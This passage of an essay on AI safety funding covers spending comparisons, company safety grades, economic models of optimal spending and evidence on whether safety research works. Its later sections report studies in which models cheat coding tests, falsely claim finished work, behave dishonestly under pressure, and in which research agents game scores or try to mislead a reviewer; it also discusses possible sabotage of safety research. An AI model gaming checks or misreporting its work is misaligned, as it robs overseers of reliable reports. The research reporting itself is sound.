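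Yearly research spending is a better comparison. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 on computing power for research and development. Donors gave the whole safety field about a ninth of that in 2025. Companies' own safety research should count too. If Olson's 373 people cost $1 million each, they add $373 million and bring the safety total to about $930 million, still less than a fifth of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research computing. The companies' computing power for safety would add an unknown amount. The $5 billion also excludes OpenAI's researchers' pay and everything its competitors spent.

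Olson's 3.4% probably makes safety look smaller than it is within the companies. The 11,000 employees include lawyers, recruiters and sales staff, who don't do capability research. If only a third of them were researchers and engineers, safety staff would equal about 10% of that group. The share of conference papers is also misleading, because the papers that aren't about safety include mathematical theory and applications to biology, and few of them are attempts to build a superintelligence.

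Some work is both safety and product development. The cost of training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, could be listed under either. Even on generous assumptions about what counts, safety work is a small part of the total. Economic models are needed to estimate how large it should be, since the right ratio of safety to other work need not be close to one to one.

### Grades for the companies

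In July, experts graded nine AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). In existential safety, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. This was the industry's weakest category of the six. According to the summary, no company exceeded a C-, which is true, but the highest grade in the table is a D+.

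The Future of Life Institute collected evidence until June 3, 2026 from company documents, research papers, news reports and a survey. Seven outside experts gave the grades, and the institute averaged them. The reviewers credited some efforts, including Anthropic's filters against dangerous requests and DeepMind's commitments on monitoring, but called them "entirely inadequate". They also doubted two popular lines of research, interpretability and reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer, arguing that detecting a problem doesn't prevent it. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which fits Mentat's report that the team has two or three people.

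The best grade for existential safety has barely changed since the previous edition, from December 2025, in which no company scored above a D, according to The Independent. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to certain dangers.

The grades warrant some caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey, so the reviewers wouldn't have seen any private safety work there. The institute has called for a ban on developing superintelligence, and several reviewers were already worried about the risk. One of them, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 statement on extinction. A panel of people who see AI as a normal technology might have given Anthropic a B.

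The reviewers also graded companies against an absolute standard, not on how much work they do. Anthropic has the largest technical safety team of any company in McAleese's count and still got a D+. Evan Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, which is consistent with the low grade. A company could double its safety staff without improving its grade if the new researchers found nothing that the reviewers trusted.

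## How much spending the stakes would justify

Governments decide how much to spend on making people safer by starting from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American agencies estimate it by asking people directly or by looking at their behavior, such as what they pay for bike helmets and how much extra they earn for dangerous jobs.

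The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied the method to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Jones points out that if the danger falls within two decades, this could justify spending about 5% of GDP every year. By comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly through lost economic activity, to limit a pandemic that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. But the $100,000 figure is for removing the whole risk, which nobody can offer, and the rest of the paper examines spending that removes only part of it.

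### Jones's model

A typical person has an income, spends some of it (x) on reducing the risk and consumes the rest (c). The danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years, and kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as spending rises. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption now, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts V because it lies in the future. Spending more means consuming less now but having a better chance of living to enjoy V. The best amount is the one at which the last dollar costs exactly as much as it gains, and Jones rearranges that condition into a simple product:

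spending / consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. Americans each consume about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. For a lower bound, Jones assumes an effectiveness of 0.01, so doubling spending would cut a 1% risk only to about 0.993%. The result is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

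In a talk in July 2025, Jones reached the same 1.8% by assuming a risk ten times smaller (0.1%) and an effectiveness ten times greater (0.1). Both sets of numbers are reasonable guesses, but neither is based on measurements of what safety spending achieves.

The full model needs a rule for how the risk responds to money. In the baseline case the risk is 1%, at most half of it can be removed, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. If G is total spending, measured in years of GDP, then

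remaining risk = 1% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^G)

The table gives the best level of spending under this rule and some variations on it.

| Assumptions | Best spending, % of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
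| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with random ones. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the share of that risk that spending could remove from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%. The zeros came from cases where the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. At the baseline, for example, lowering the assumed initial risk from 1% to 0.1% reduces the best level of spending to zero.

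Except for the last row of the table, these results assign no value to future generations. V is the value of the remaining lives of people alive now, and losing all those lives is enough to produce large estimates. The argument therefore doesn't depend on Bostrom's 10^16 future lives, and Thorstad's objections to that figure don't affect it.

### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

However, the percentages look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. At the baseline, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers each person's chance of dying from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000, so the model's optimal spending is about four times what people are supposed to be willing to pay.

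The mismatch seems to arise because the calculation counts ten years of spending toward reducing the risk but only one year of lost consumption as a cost. If all ten years count as a cost, the first dollar in the baseline case buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is nothing. The simulations have the same problem, so 8.1% is also too high, and the optimum should be zero in more than a third of them.

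The case for spending still holds, but it now depends much more on how large the risk is. With the cost counted in full and everything else at the baseline, spending is worthwhile when the initial risk is above roughly 2.4%. At 5%, the median answer in AI Impacts' survey, the best level is about 8% of GDP a year for a decade. If Jones's lower bound has to cover ten years, it also falls from 1.8% of GDP a year to 0.18%. For the United States that is about $56 billion a year, still some thirty times what donors worldwide expect to give AI safety in 2026.

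It may be more useful to ask how much a given sum would have to reduce the risk to be worth spending. Valued at $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. Spending 1% of US GDP for a year would then pay for itself if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 11,000. The $1.8 billion that donors expect to give this year would have to lower it by only about one in 1.9 million, even if we count only Americans. These thresholds don't depend on Jones's guesses about how spending affects the risk. They are low enough that someone who puts the risk at 1% and thinks research has a small chance of helping should want to fund a good deal of it.

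### From 1% of GDP to a research budget

One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. That is about 560 times the roughly $554 million that donors gave the field in 2025, and about 170 times what they expect to give in 2026. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, quotes Jones as saying that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". A forum post by Impatient_Longtermist (2025), *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM is a factor of ten), says the United States should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times the world total. That calculation uses a figure of just over $100 million for 2024, which is now badly out of date.

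Even the smaller multiples don't mean that research should grow 170-fold, because Jones's x is spending on anything that lowers the risk. In the pandemic, "spending" mostly meant closing businesses. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks what the investment would consist of in the case of AI, and notes that most proposals for reducing the danger also affect how fast AI develops. The economist Joshua Gans, who heard the paper presented, argues in *I think we will be ok* that the only method we know at the moment is to slow AI dramatically, which he says won't happen because AI is too valuable.

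Gans overstates this, since companies do use some research to make their systems safer. But Lashkari puts American investment in AI at about 1% of GDP. A government that halted that investment for a year could therefore give up about $310 billion without funding any research. Jones's argument might justify that loss, but we still wouldn't know whether alignment researchers need larger grants.

The effectiveness of the spending is also an assumption. At the end of his talk, Jones listed as open questions how much the world spends now and what evidence there is that the spending works. In a comment on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, one reader pointed out that people who work on AI risk often accuse one another of making it worse, and worried that $100 billion a year could do more harm than good. In Jones's model, extra money can be wasted but can never raise the risk.

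An optimal total also doesn't determine how fast spending should rise to reach it. Going from $1.8 billion a year to $310 billion takes more than seven doublings. At the 2025 rate of about $500,000 in donations per person working on AI safety, $310 billion would pay for 620,000 people, and the field had about 1,100. Computing power is easier to buy than experienced researchers are to hire, so a crash programme would probably spend most of its money on chips.

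### Shulman and Thornley's package

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley also use the value of a statistical life, but they price a list of specific measures. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate a risk of about 1.85% over ten years, which gives each American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe.

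Their package includes vaccines, better protective equipment, arms control, AI safety research and a network that would look for new pathogens in waterways and sewage. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans follows in a few steps:

1. A catastrophe kills at least five of the world's nine billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
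2. Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

The package passes a cost-benefit test with cautious inputs for the value of life and the discount rate. About 80% of the American years of life it saves would belong to people who are already alive, so it still passes, with benefits of $517 billion, if later generations are given no weight. Shulman and Thornley think this matters politically, because a government that treated the loss of future generations as an overwhelming moral disaster would have to impose extreme costs on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would remove it from office. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis asks people to pay little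 more than their own safety is worth to them.

The weak part of the argument is the 0.1-point figure, which Shulman and Thornley support only by calling it a low bar. AI safety and governance might also cost only "up to $10 billion" over the decade, about 3% of the costs they itemise. The pathogen network alone would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run. At their valuation, $10 billion for AI would break even if it lowered the risk by about one in 65,000. But $10 billion over ten years is $1 billion a year, and private donors expect to give more than that in 2026, so anyone who treated the $10 billion as a target would conclude that the field already has enough money.

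Shulman and Thornley were only guessing what useful AI work might cost the US government, not setting a target. Their method could justify far more spending if there were good projects to fund.

### A third of the budget, or the price of an asteroid

Some proposals instead tie safety spending to the size of the industry. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A share like this is easy to remember, and it raises safety spending automatically as companies spend more on capabilities. But it isn't based on an estimate of the risk or of what the research would achieve, and "ethical use" covers a lot of work unrelated to superintelligence.

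The sums would be large. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion training its models in 2025. A third of that is nearly $1.4 billion, more than twice what all donors gave AI safety that year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* cites Greg Brockman's testimony that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. If half of that goes to research, as it did in 2025, a third of the research spending would be about $8 billion. Anthropic estimates that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026, so it would have to increase that share more than fivefold to reach a third.

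How much computing power a proposed share would give safety depends on what it is a share of. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, has suggested that safety should get at least 25% of a company's computing power, starting at perhaps 5%. That share applies to all the company's computing, including what it uses to serve customers. It is therefore larger than a third of research computing, which would be only 17% of the total if research takes half.

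Spending on asteroid defence suggests a much lower figure. Judith Chevalier, an economist who commented on Jones's paper, chose this comparison because a large enough asteroid could kill everyone and a country that deflects one protects the whole world. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) estimates that the United States has spent at most about $3 billion on the problem, including a successful test in 2022 that changed an asteroid's path. If this spending lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000, it would save about 4,000 lives on average, at roughly $750,000 each, a tenth of the value per life that Jones's model would use.

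Chevalier's figure is rough because it treats an asteroid that destroys one American city as if it killed everyone in the country. Excluding those smaller asteroids raises the implied value of a life to about $1.2 million, still far below $7.5 million. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing.

Perhaps people don't think extinction is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths, in which case Jones's numbers are too high. But only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA should do no work on asteroid defence, so indifference is a poor explanation. Chevalier suggests that voters may find very small probabilities hard to judge and that countries may leave the bill to others. Both problems are likely to be worse with AI, because its risk is more disputed and slowing it down costs money. Past spending on asteroids is good evidence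 of what governments will do, but it may itself be too low.

The comparisons spread across four orders of magnitude.

| Yardstick | Amount a year |
|---|---|
| Jones's average over all simulations, 8.1% of US GDP | $2.5 trillion |
| 1% of US GDP | $310 billion |
| The share of GDP that Lashkari gives for US climate spending, 0.6–1.2% | $190–370 billion |
| Jones's lower bound, spread over ten years | $56 billion |
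| A third of OpenAI's research computing in 2026 | About $8 billion |
| AI safety and governance in Shulman and Thornley's package | Up to $1 billion |
| US asteroid defence in 2025 | $300 million |

Expected donations in 2026 are $1.8 billion, which is more than the two lowest figures and far less than the rest. People can make AI safety look underfunded by comparing it with spending on climate change, or well funded by comparing it with spending on asteroids, but neither comparison accounts for what the next dollar would buy.

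Donors also have to compare AI safety research with global health charities, which governments can usually ignore. A reader of Impatient_Longtermist's post noted that the best of these charities save a life for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of the $10 million in Jones's calculation. A project that saves American lives at $5 million each would therefore be a bargain for a US agency, but a donor who values all lives equally could save far more people by giving to those charities. To match them, AI safety research has to be far more effective than Jones's argument requires, unless the donor also counts future generations.

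### When to do the safety work

A company that has settled on a safety budget still has to choose when to spend it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), by Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, models this choice for one AI company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, the dangerous period begins when AI fully automates programming and ends when AI beats top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, with 50% of computing power going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

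The danger at any moment is

danger = (risk from running the current model + risk from making it stronger) × e^(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of about 0.69 in S halves all the remaining danger. Slowing capability research gives S more time to grow, but it also adds months of exposure to each dangerous model. If H is the total danger over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

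Gan assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed. Customers then give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period, or about two months' worth. If the company uses the freed computing power to hold safety's share of computing at a constant 14.8%, the probability falls to 57.7%. If it does more of the safety work early, the probability falls to 51%. Safety then starts with more than a third of all computing and drops back to 5% about halfway through the gain in capability.

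Early work does more because it reduces all the later danger, while late work protects only the last few months. Customers also lose less from early work. The company has fewer chips at the start and its models are weaker, so an hour of computing is worth less to them.

If the full-speed probability is 25%, the same plan lowers it to 14%. This is the same finding, because H falls by about 49% in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second. Given its assumptions, the model estimates the proportion of the danger that safety work removes, but the reader has to supply the full-speed probability.

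The most important of those assumptions concerns the productivity of safety research. Gan sets this productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. This implies that eight months of safety work at the ordinary 5% share would halve all later danger, which would be extraordinary progress. Both probabilities come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and used 40% for a system of legal limits on risk, not a pause. Gan acknowledges reinterpreting the 40% figure and says that matching it doesn't validate the model.

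Extra computing power speeds up safety learning only modestly. Half of that learning needs no dedicated computing, because the company learns by studying the models it already runs. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of computing power, so nearly tripling that share, from 5% to 14.8%, speeds up learning by only 36%. Returns also diminish as customers give up more of their services. Doubling that sacrifice from 34.5% to 69.1% lowers the chance of catastrophe, under the best plan at each level, from 36% to 30%.

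The computing power could also come from capability research. In the baseline, taking it from customers does less harm if they can use all the computing that the company frees when the dangerous period ends, because they would then lose a lot from any delay. If research takes more than about 64% of computing, the company should slow its capability research instead. In Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers, which would be above that threshold if it were all research. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%.

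The model also assumes that safety knowledge keeps its full value as AI gets stronger, and that the danger stops after the 18 months. The results depend heavily on the second assumption. When Gan tested a constant plan with the same 11.5% sacrifice by customers in a version where some danger continues afterwards, the probability of catastrophe was 99.25%.

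## Whether more research would reduce the risk

Jones and Gan both had to guess how much a given amount of safety research reduces the risk, because nobody has measured it. The reduction could be almost zero, because researchers might prepare for the wrong kind of machine, make AI more capable in the process, or publish results that don't hold up. The main reason for optimism is that AI agents have recently begun to do some kinds of alignment research well and very cheaply.

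### Preparing for machines that don't exist yet

Andrew Ng objected that nobody can do useful research on machines that don't exist. We can partly test this by comparing research from before 2015 with the systems companies later built.

One prediction from that period has held up. In 2014 Stuart Russell warned about badly chosen goals, in a passage quoted in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). He argued that when a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the rest to extreme values, which could be disastrous if people care about one of them. For example, programmers who tell an AI agent to make their software pass a set of tests also want the software to work, but the tests may not fully check that. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites company figures for impossible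 coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Researchers now have benchmarks for this kind of failure and train models to avoid it, but the prediction didn't cover how often models would cheat or how to prevent it.

MIRI's attempt at a remedy has been much less useful in practice. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI turned to technical research in 2013 with a highly theoretical agenda called Agent Foundations, and added a second agenda on machine learning in 2016. The theorists wanted a complete account of ideal reasoning. They asked, for example, what probability a reasoner should give to a mathematical fact it has no time to work out, and how it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. Companies instead built language models by training large networks on text, and the theories don't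 describe how those networks reason.

In the comments on *What just happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment on the forum LessWrong, an early contributor to the theory calls it an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy without much connection to the AI systems now in development. Another participant replies that physics also looked too complicated for a simple law before Newton, and a third adds that only a few people have tried to find such a theory of intelligence. A MIRI employee, commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, defends the work as "a slam dunk at the time" and says its ideas became foundational to discussions of agency. That may be true, but ideas that influence how people discuss agents don't necessarily help anyone control an agent.

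Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but the difference between them makes sense. Russell could make his prediction by assuming only that a system would optimise something, whereas a remedy usually depends on how the system works. Early research therefore seems better suited to identifying possible failures than to producing finished solutions.

### Safety work that makes AI more capable

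Some safety research has probably brought powerful AI closer. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model is trained to give answers that the second scores highly. From 2017, researchers who were worried about alignment developed this as a way to teach goals that nobody can write down exactly. It also made language models much more useful to customers. OpenAI used it in ChatGPT, whose success in late 2022 set off a race with Google.

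A participant in the discussion of *What just happened* accuses the alignment community of advancing capability faster than alignment, the opposite of what it set out to do. Another suggests that capability was easier to advance, in which case no realistic strategy may have had a better ratio of alignment to capability progress. Defenders of human feedback add that companies would have found the method anyway, and that training on well-written sample conversations would have produced a chatbot almost as good. These replies are reasonable, but if companies would have developed the method anyway, its early invention did less good as well as less harm, and safety researchers can claim less credit for it.

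It would be hard to avoid this problem by funding only research that can't advance AI capabilities. Critch and Krueger considered possible harmful side effects for each of the 29 research directions in their 2020 report, and they explain that leaving out every direction that might have such effects would have left the document nearly empty. Funders therefore need to compare how much a project helps safety with how much it speeds up the rest of AI development.

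### What a better safety score means

Ren and colleagues tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, using the single factor that best explained the models' results on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. This factor accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then compared the models' ranking on each safety benchmark with their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were the same, and −100% would mean they were reversed. The table gives some of the results. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

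| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used to study scalable oversight) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
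| GCG | Resisting computer-generated text that defeats safeguards | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at only 67.5% on average, so the first four benchmarks in the table are hard to tell apart from capability tests. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study had this problem. A company could train a larger model, get a better score and advertise it as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". The choice of formula alone can create the problem. One common measure of how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, and another had 20.1%.

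The low and negative correlations are the most useful to a donor. If a property improves as models get larger, paying researchers to improve it may add little to what would have happened anyway. Sycophancy got worse as models got more capable, so reducing it required separate work.

Ren and colleagues found that more capable models score higher on many safety tests, not that safety research speeds up capability. They also conclude that alignment theory is a "counterproductive" way to set priorities. But a correlation among the chat models of 2024 is weak evidence about a theory of superintelligence, because a superintelligent system might understand ethics perfectly and still not care about it.

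Later researchers have tried to build better tests. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise appears to believe. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be less honest (a correlation of −59.9%), although larger models knew more facts. None of the leading models in its main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases.

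The follow-up by Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe, and 52.7% of them are. Its main score, known as F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If a model calls everything unsafe, and p is the proportion that really is, then

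F1 = 2p / (1 + p) = 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69

That was higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The three benchmarks that most of the models completed also ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B ranked first on the test of not carrying out harmful tasks, but on R-Judge it correctly labeled only 4% of harmless records as safe. Its first place may partly reflect incompetence, because that test gives a higher safety score to a model that completes less of a harmful task, whether or not it refuses. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes the related point that GPT-5 may look less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 can help design weapons.

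So a higher safety score is weak evidence that research has reduced the danger. It is more convincing to test the same model with and without a safety method and check that its other abilities haven't changed. There is some evidence of this kind. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, reports that safety training reduced models' vulnerability substantially more than greater capability alone would predict.

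### How often anyone checks the results

Even a well-designed experiment can give a wrong result, and some evidence suggests that alignment researchers rarely get outside confirmation. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously.

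With ten papers, the 95% confidence interval for the share of alignment papers with independent verification runs from 0% to 27.8%. If a quarter of all alignment papers had independent verification, a random sample of ten would still contain none of them about 6% of the time. Navaie coded all the papers alone and treats the result as indicative until a larger study, with two coders and at least 30 papers, is complete.

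The measure itself is a bigger weakness. Other researchers usually replicate a result after its publication, so the original paper can't cite them. The pilot shows that the ten teams published without outside confirmation, but not whether anyone checked their results later. Navaie also scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on a broader standard that includes making replication possible. Navaie describes the scores as near zero in every area, but in the accompanying table only the papers on testing models for harmful behaviour scored 0. Papers on interpretability and robustness scored 1, and those on human feedback averaged 0.75.

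Early findings can easily mislead. Wang and colleagues tested seven models and found a correlation of −0.64 between two kinds of safety, which looked like a strong trade-off. When they expanded the sample to 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A company that relied on the first result might have given up one kind of safety for no reason. Some extra research money would therefore be well spent on repeating existing experiments, which brings researchers less credit than running new ones.

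### Ten failures that AI agents reduced

The strongest evidence that more research could help comes from an experiment at Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known problems in small open models, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw the score and started again, for up to 48 hours. They shared their results and could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

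Each agent tried to improve its model on three to five benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction it closed of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, and its overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scored zero overall, so the agents couldn't succeed by improving the model only on the easiest benchmark. The experimenters also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

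For all ten problems, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also mostly appeared in audits where another AI holds long conversations with the model and tries to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. These researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. On three of these problems, no human idea improved every benchmark without harming the model's general abilities. The agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction.

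Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. People had one attempt and never saw a result, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. But the agents' real advantage is that they can repeat attempts cheaply. Each costs about $4 an hour to run, so five of them working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips for training, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time.

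People will need weaker, trusted AI systems to help align stronger ones. In an early study, Claude Sonnet 5 was used to align an unfinished version of a stronger model, Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had brought the unfinished model's score on an alignment audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. However, the unfinished model had already received some alignment training, the two models were close in ability, and Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to choose its method.

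The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a better score by chance, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans. None of the methods in the final results came from cheating. Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined agent might evade it more successfully.

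### Research that is hard to judge

Researchers already knew how to measure all ten problems, but nobody has a benchmark for whether a superintelligence would turn against people once it could. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that automated research could therefore produce a convincing but badly wrong assurance that the next model is safe, even if no AI tries to deceive anyone.

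One argument begins with tasks on which human judgement is systematically unreliable, such as deciding what an honesty test on today's model implies about a much stronger one. If people train AI agents to do alignment research by rewarding work that looks right, the errors that survive will be the ones people don't notice. In most sciences a later experiment exposes such errors, but in alignment people might first discover them when a company deploys a dangerous system.

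Combining many results is also harder than it looks, because studies can share the same errors. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2^10, or about one in 10 million. If the same AI model carried out all ten, a single blind spot could raise that chance to as high as 20%, about two million times higher.

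Deliberate sabotage by AI models would make things worse. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed cases, although two Claude models often refused to take part in the research. This result is reassuring about those models, but it doesn't address the unintentional errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

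Today's models also seem to be poor judges of which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety experiments. On 92 pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimate for people was 77%.

Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where the researchers felt strongly and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale, which makes human judgement look more dependable than it is. Before the researchers discussed their disagreements, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time. The test also treats the experts' preference as the right answer, because nobody carried out all the proposals to see which worked. A model that judged proposals better than the experts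 would therefore lose marks when it disagreed with them.

### Paying people now or waiting for machines

If AI agents can do alignment research for $4 an hour, a donor might do better to save the money for later. Work on well-understood failures that is expensive today could be nearly free in a few years, and the agents would be working on models closer to the dangerous ones. This is a good argument against paying many people to tune small models on existing benchmarks.

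That argument is much weaker against paying for better judgement. Suppose a project takes 80 days of experiments and 20 days of deciding whether to trust the results. If someone finds a way to judge results in half the time, the project takes 90 days instead of 100, so a team can complete 11% more projects. But if agents cut the experiments to almost no time, the project takes about 20 days, and the same improvement in judging roughly doubles the number of projects a team can complete. Automating experiments makes judging the bottleneck, so a method for doing it well has to be ready by the time the agents are.

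Some of the people have to be ready as well. Bowkis and colleagues expect human researchers to end up assessing work they didn't do, as a funding body does, and the field is already short of grantmakers. Someone also has to notice new failures and turn them into tests before agents can work on them.

Waiting is also dangerous because the same agents will speed up capability research. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly, since capability researchers get easier feedback and some serious failures may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days. There may be little time left for safety research by the time it is cheap. On the other hand, Baig and colleagues think future models could match people at judging proposals. If that happens soon, some of the early spending on human judges will have been wasted, though somebody would still need trustworthy examples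 to check the models against. On present evidence, the best uses of money are new tests, independent replication and ways of judging research that people can't easily follow.

### What would show that research works

None of these experiments shows whether more research lowers the risk from systems more capable than any yet tested. A test would have to compare how different amounts of research affect a model built after the research ended.

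A funder could pick one of several research teams at random and give it twice the budget of the others. Every team would study the current models, then commit to a training method and a list of the failures it expects in the next generation. Once a developer had built a more capable model, it would train one copy with each team's method and another with its usual method. Independent testers, who didn't know which copy was which, would look for serious failures, including ones that no team had predicted. The testers would first have to show that they could find planted flaws.

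More research would appear to reduce the risk if the better-funded teams' copies failed less often and this advantage lasted through several generations of increasingly capable models. At least some of those models would have to be able to do serious damage, because METR attributes today's low risk mainly to models' limited ability.

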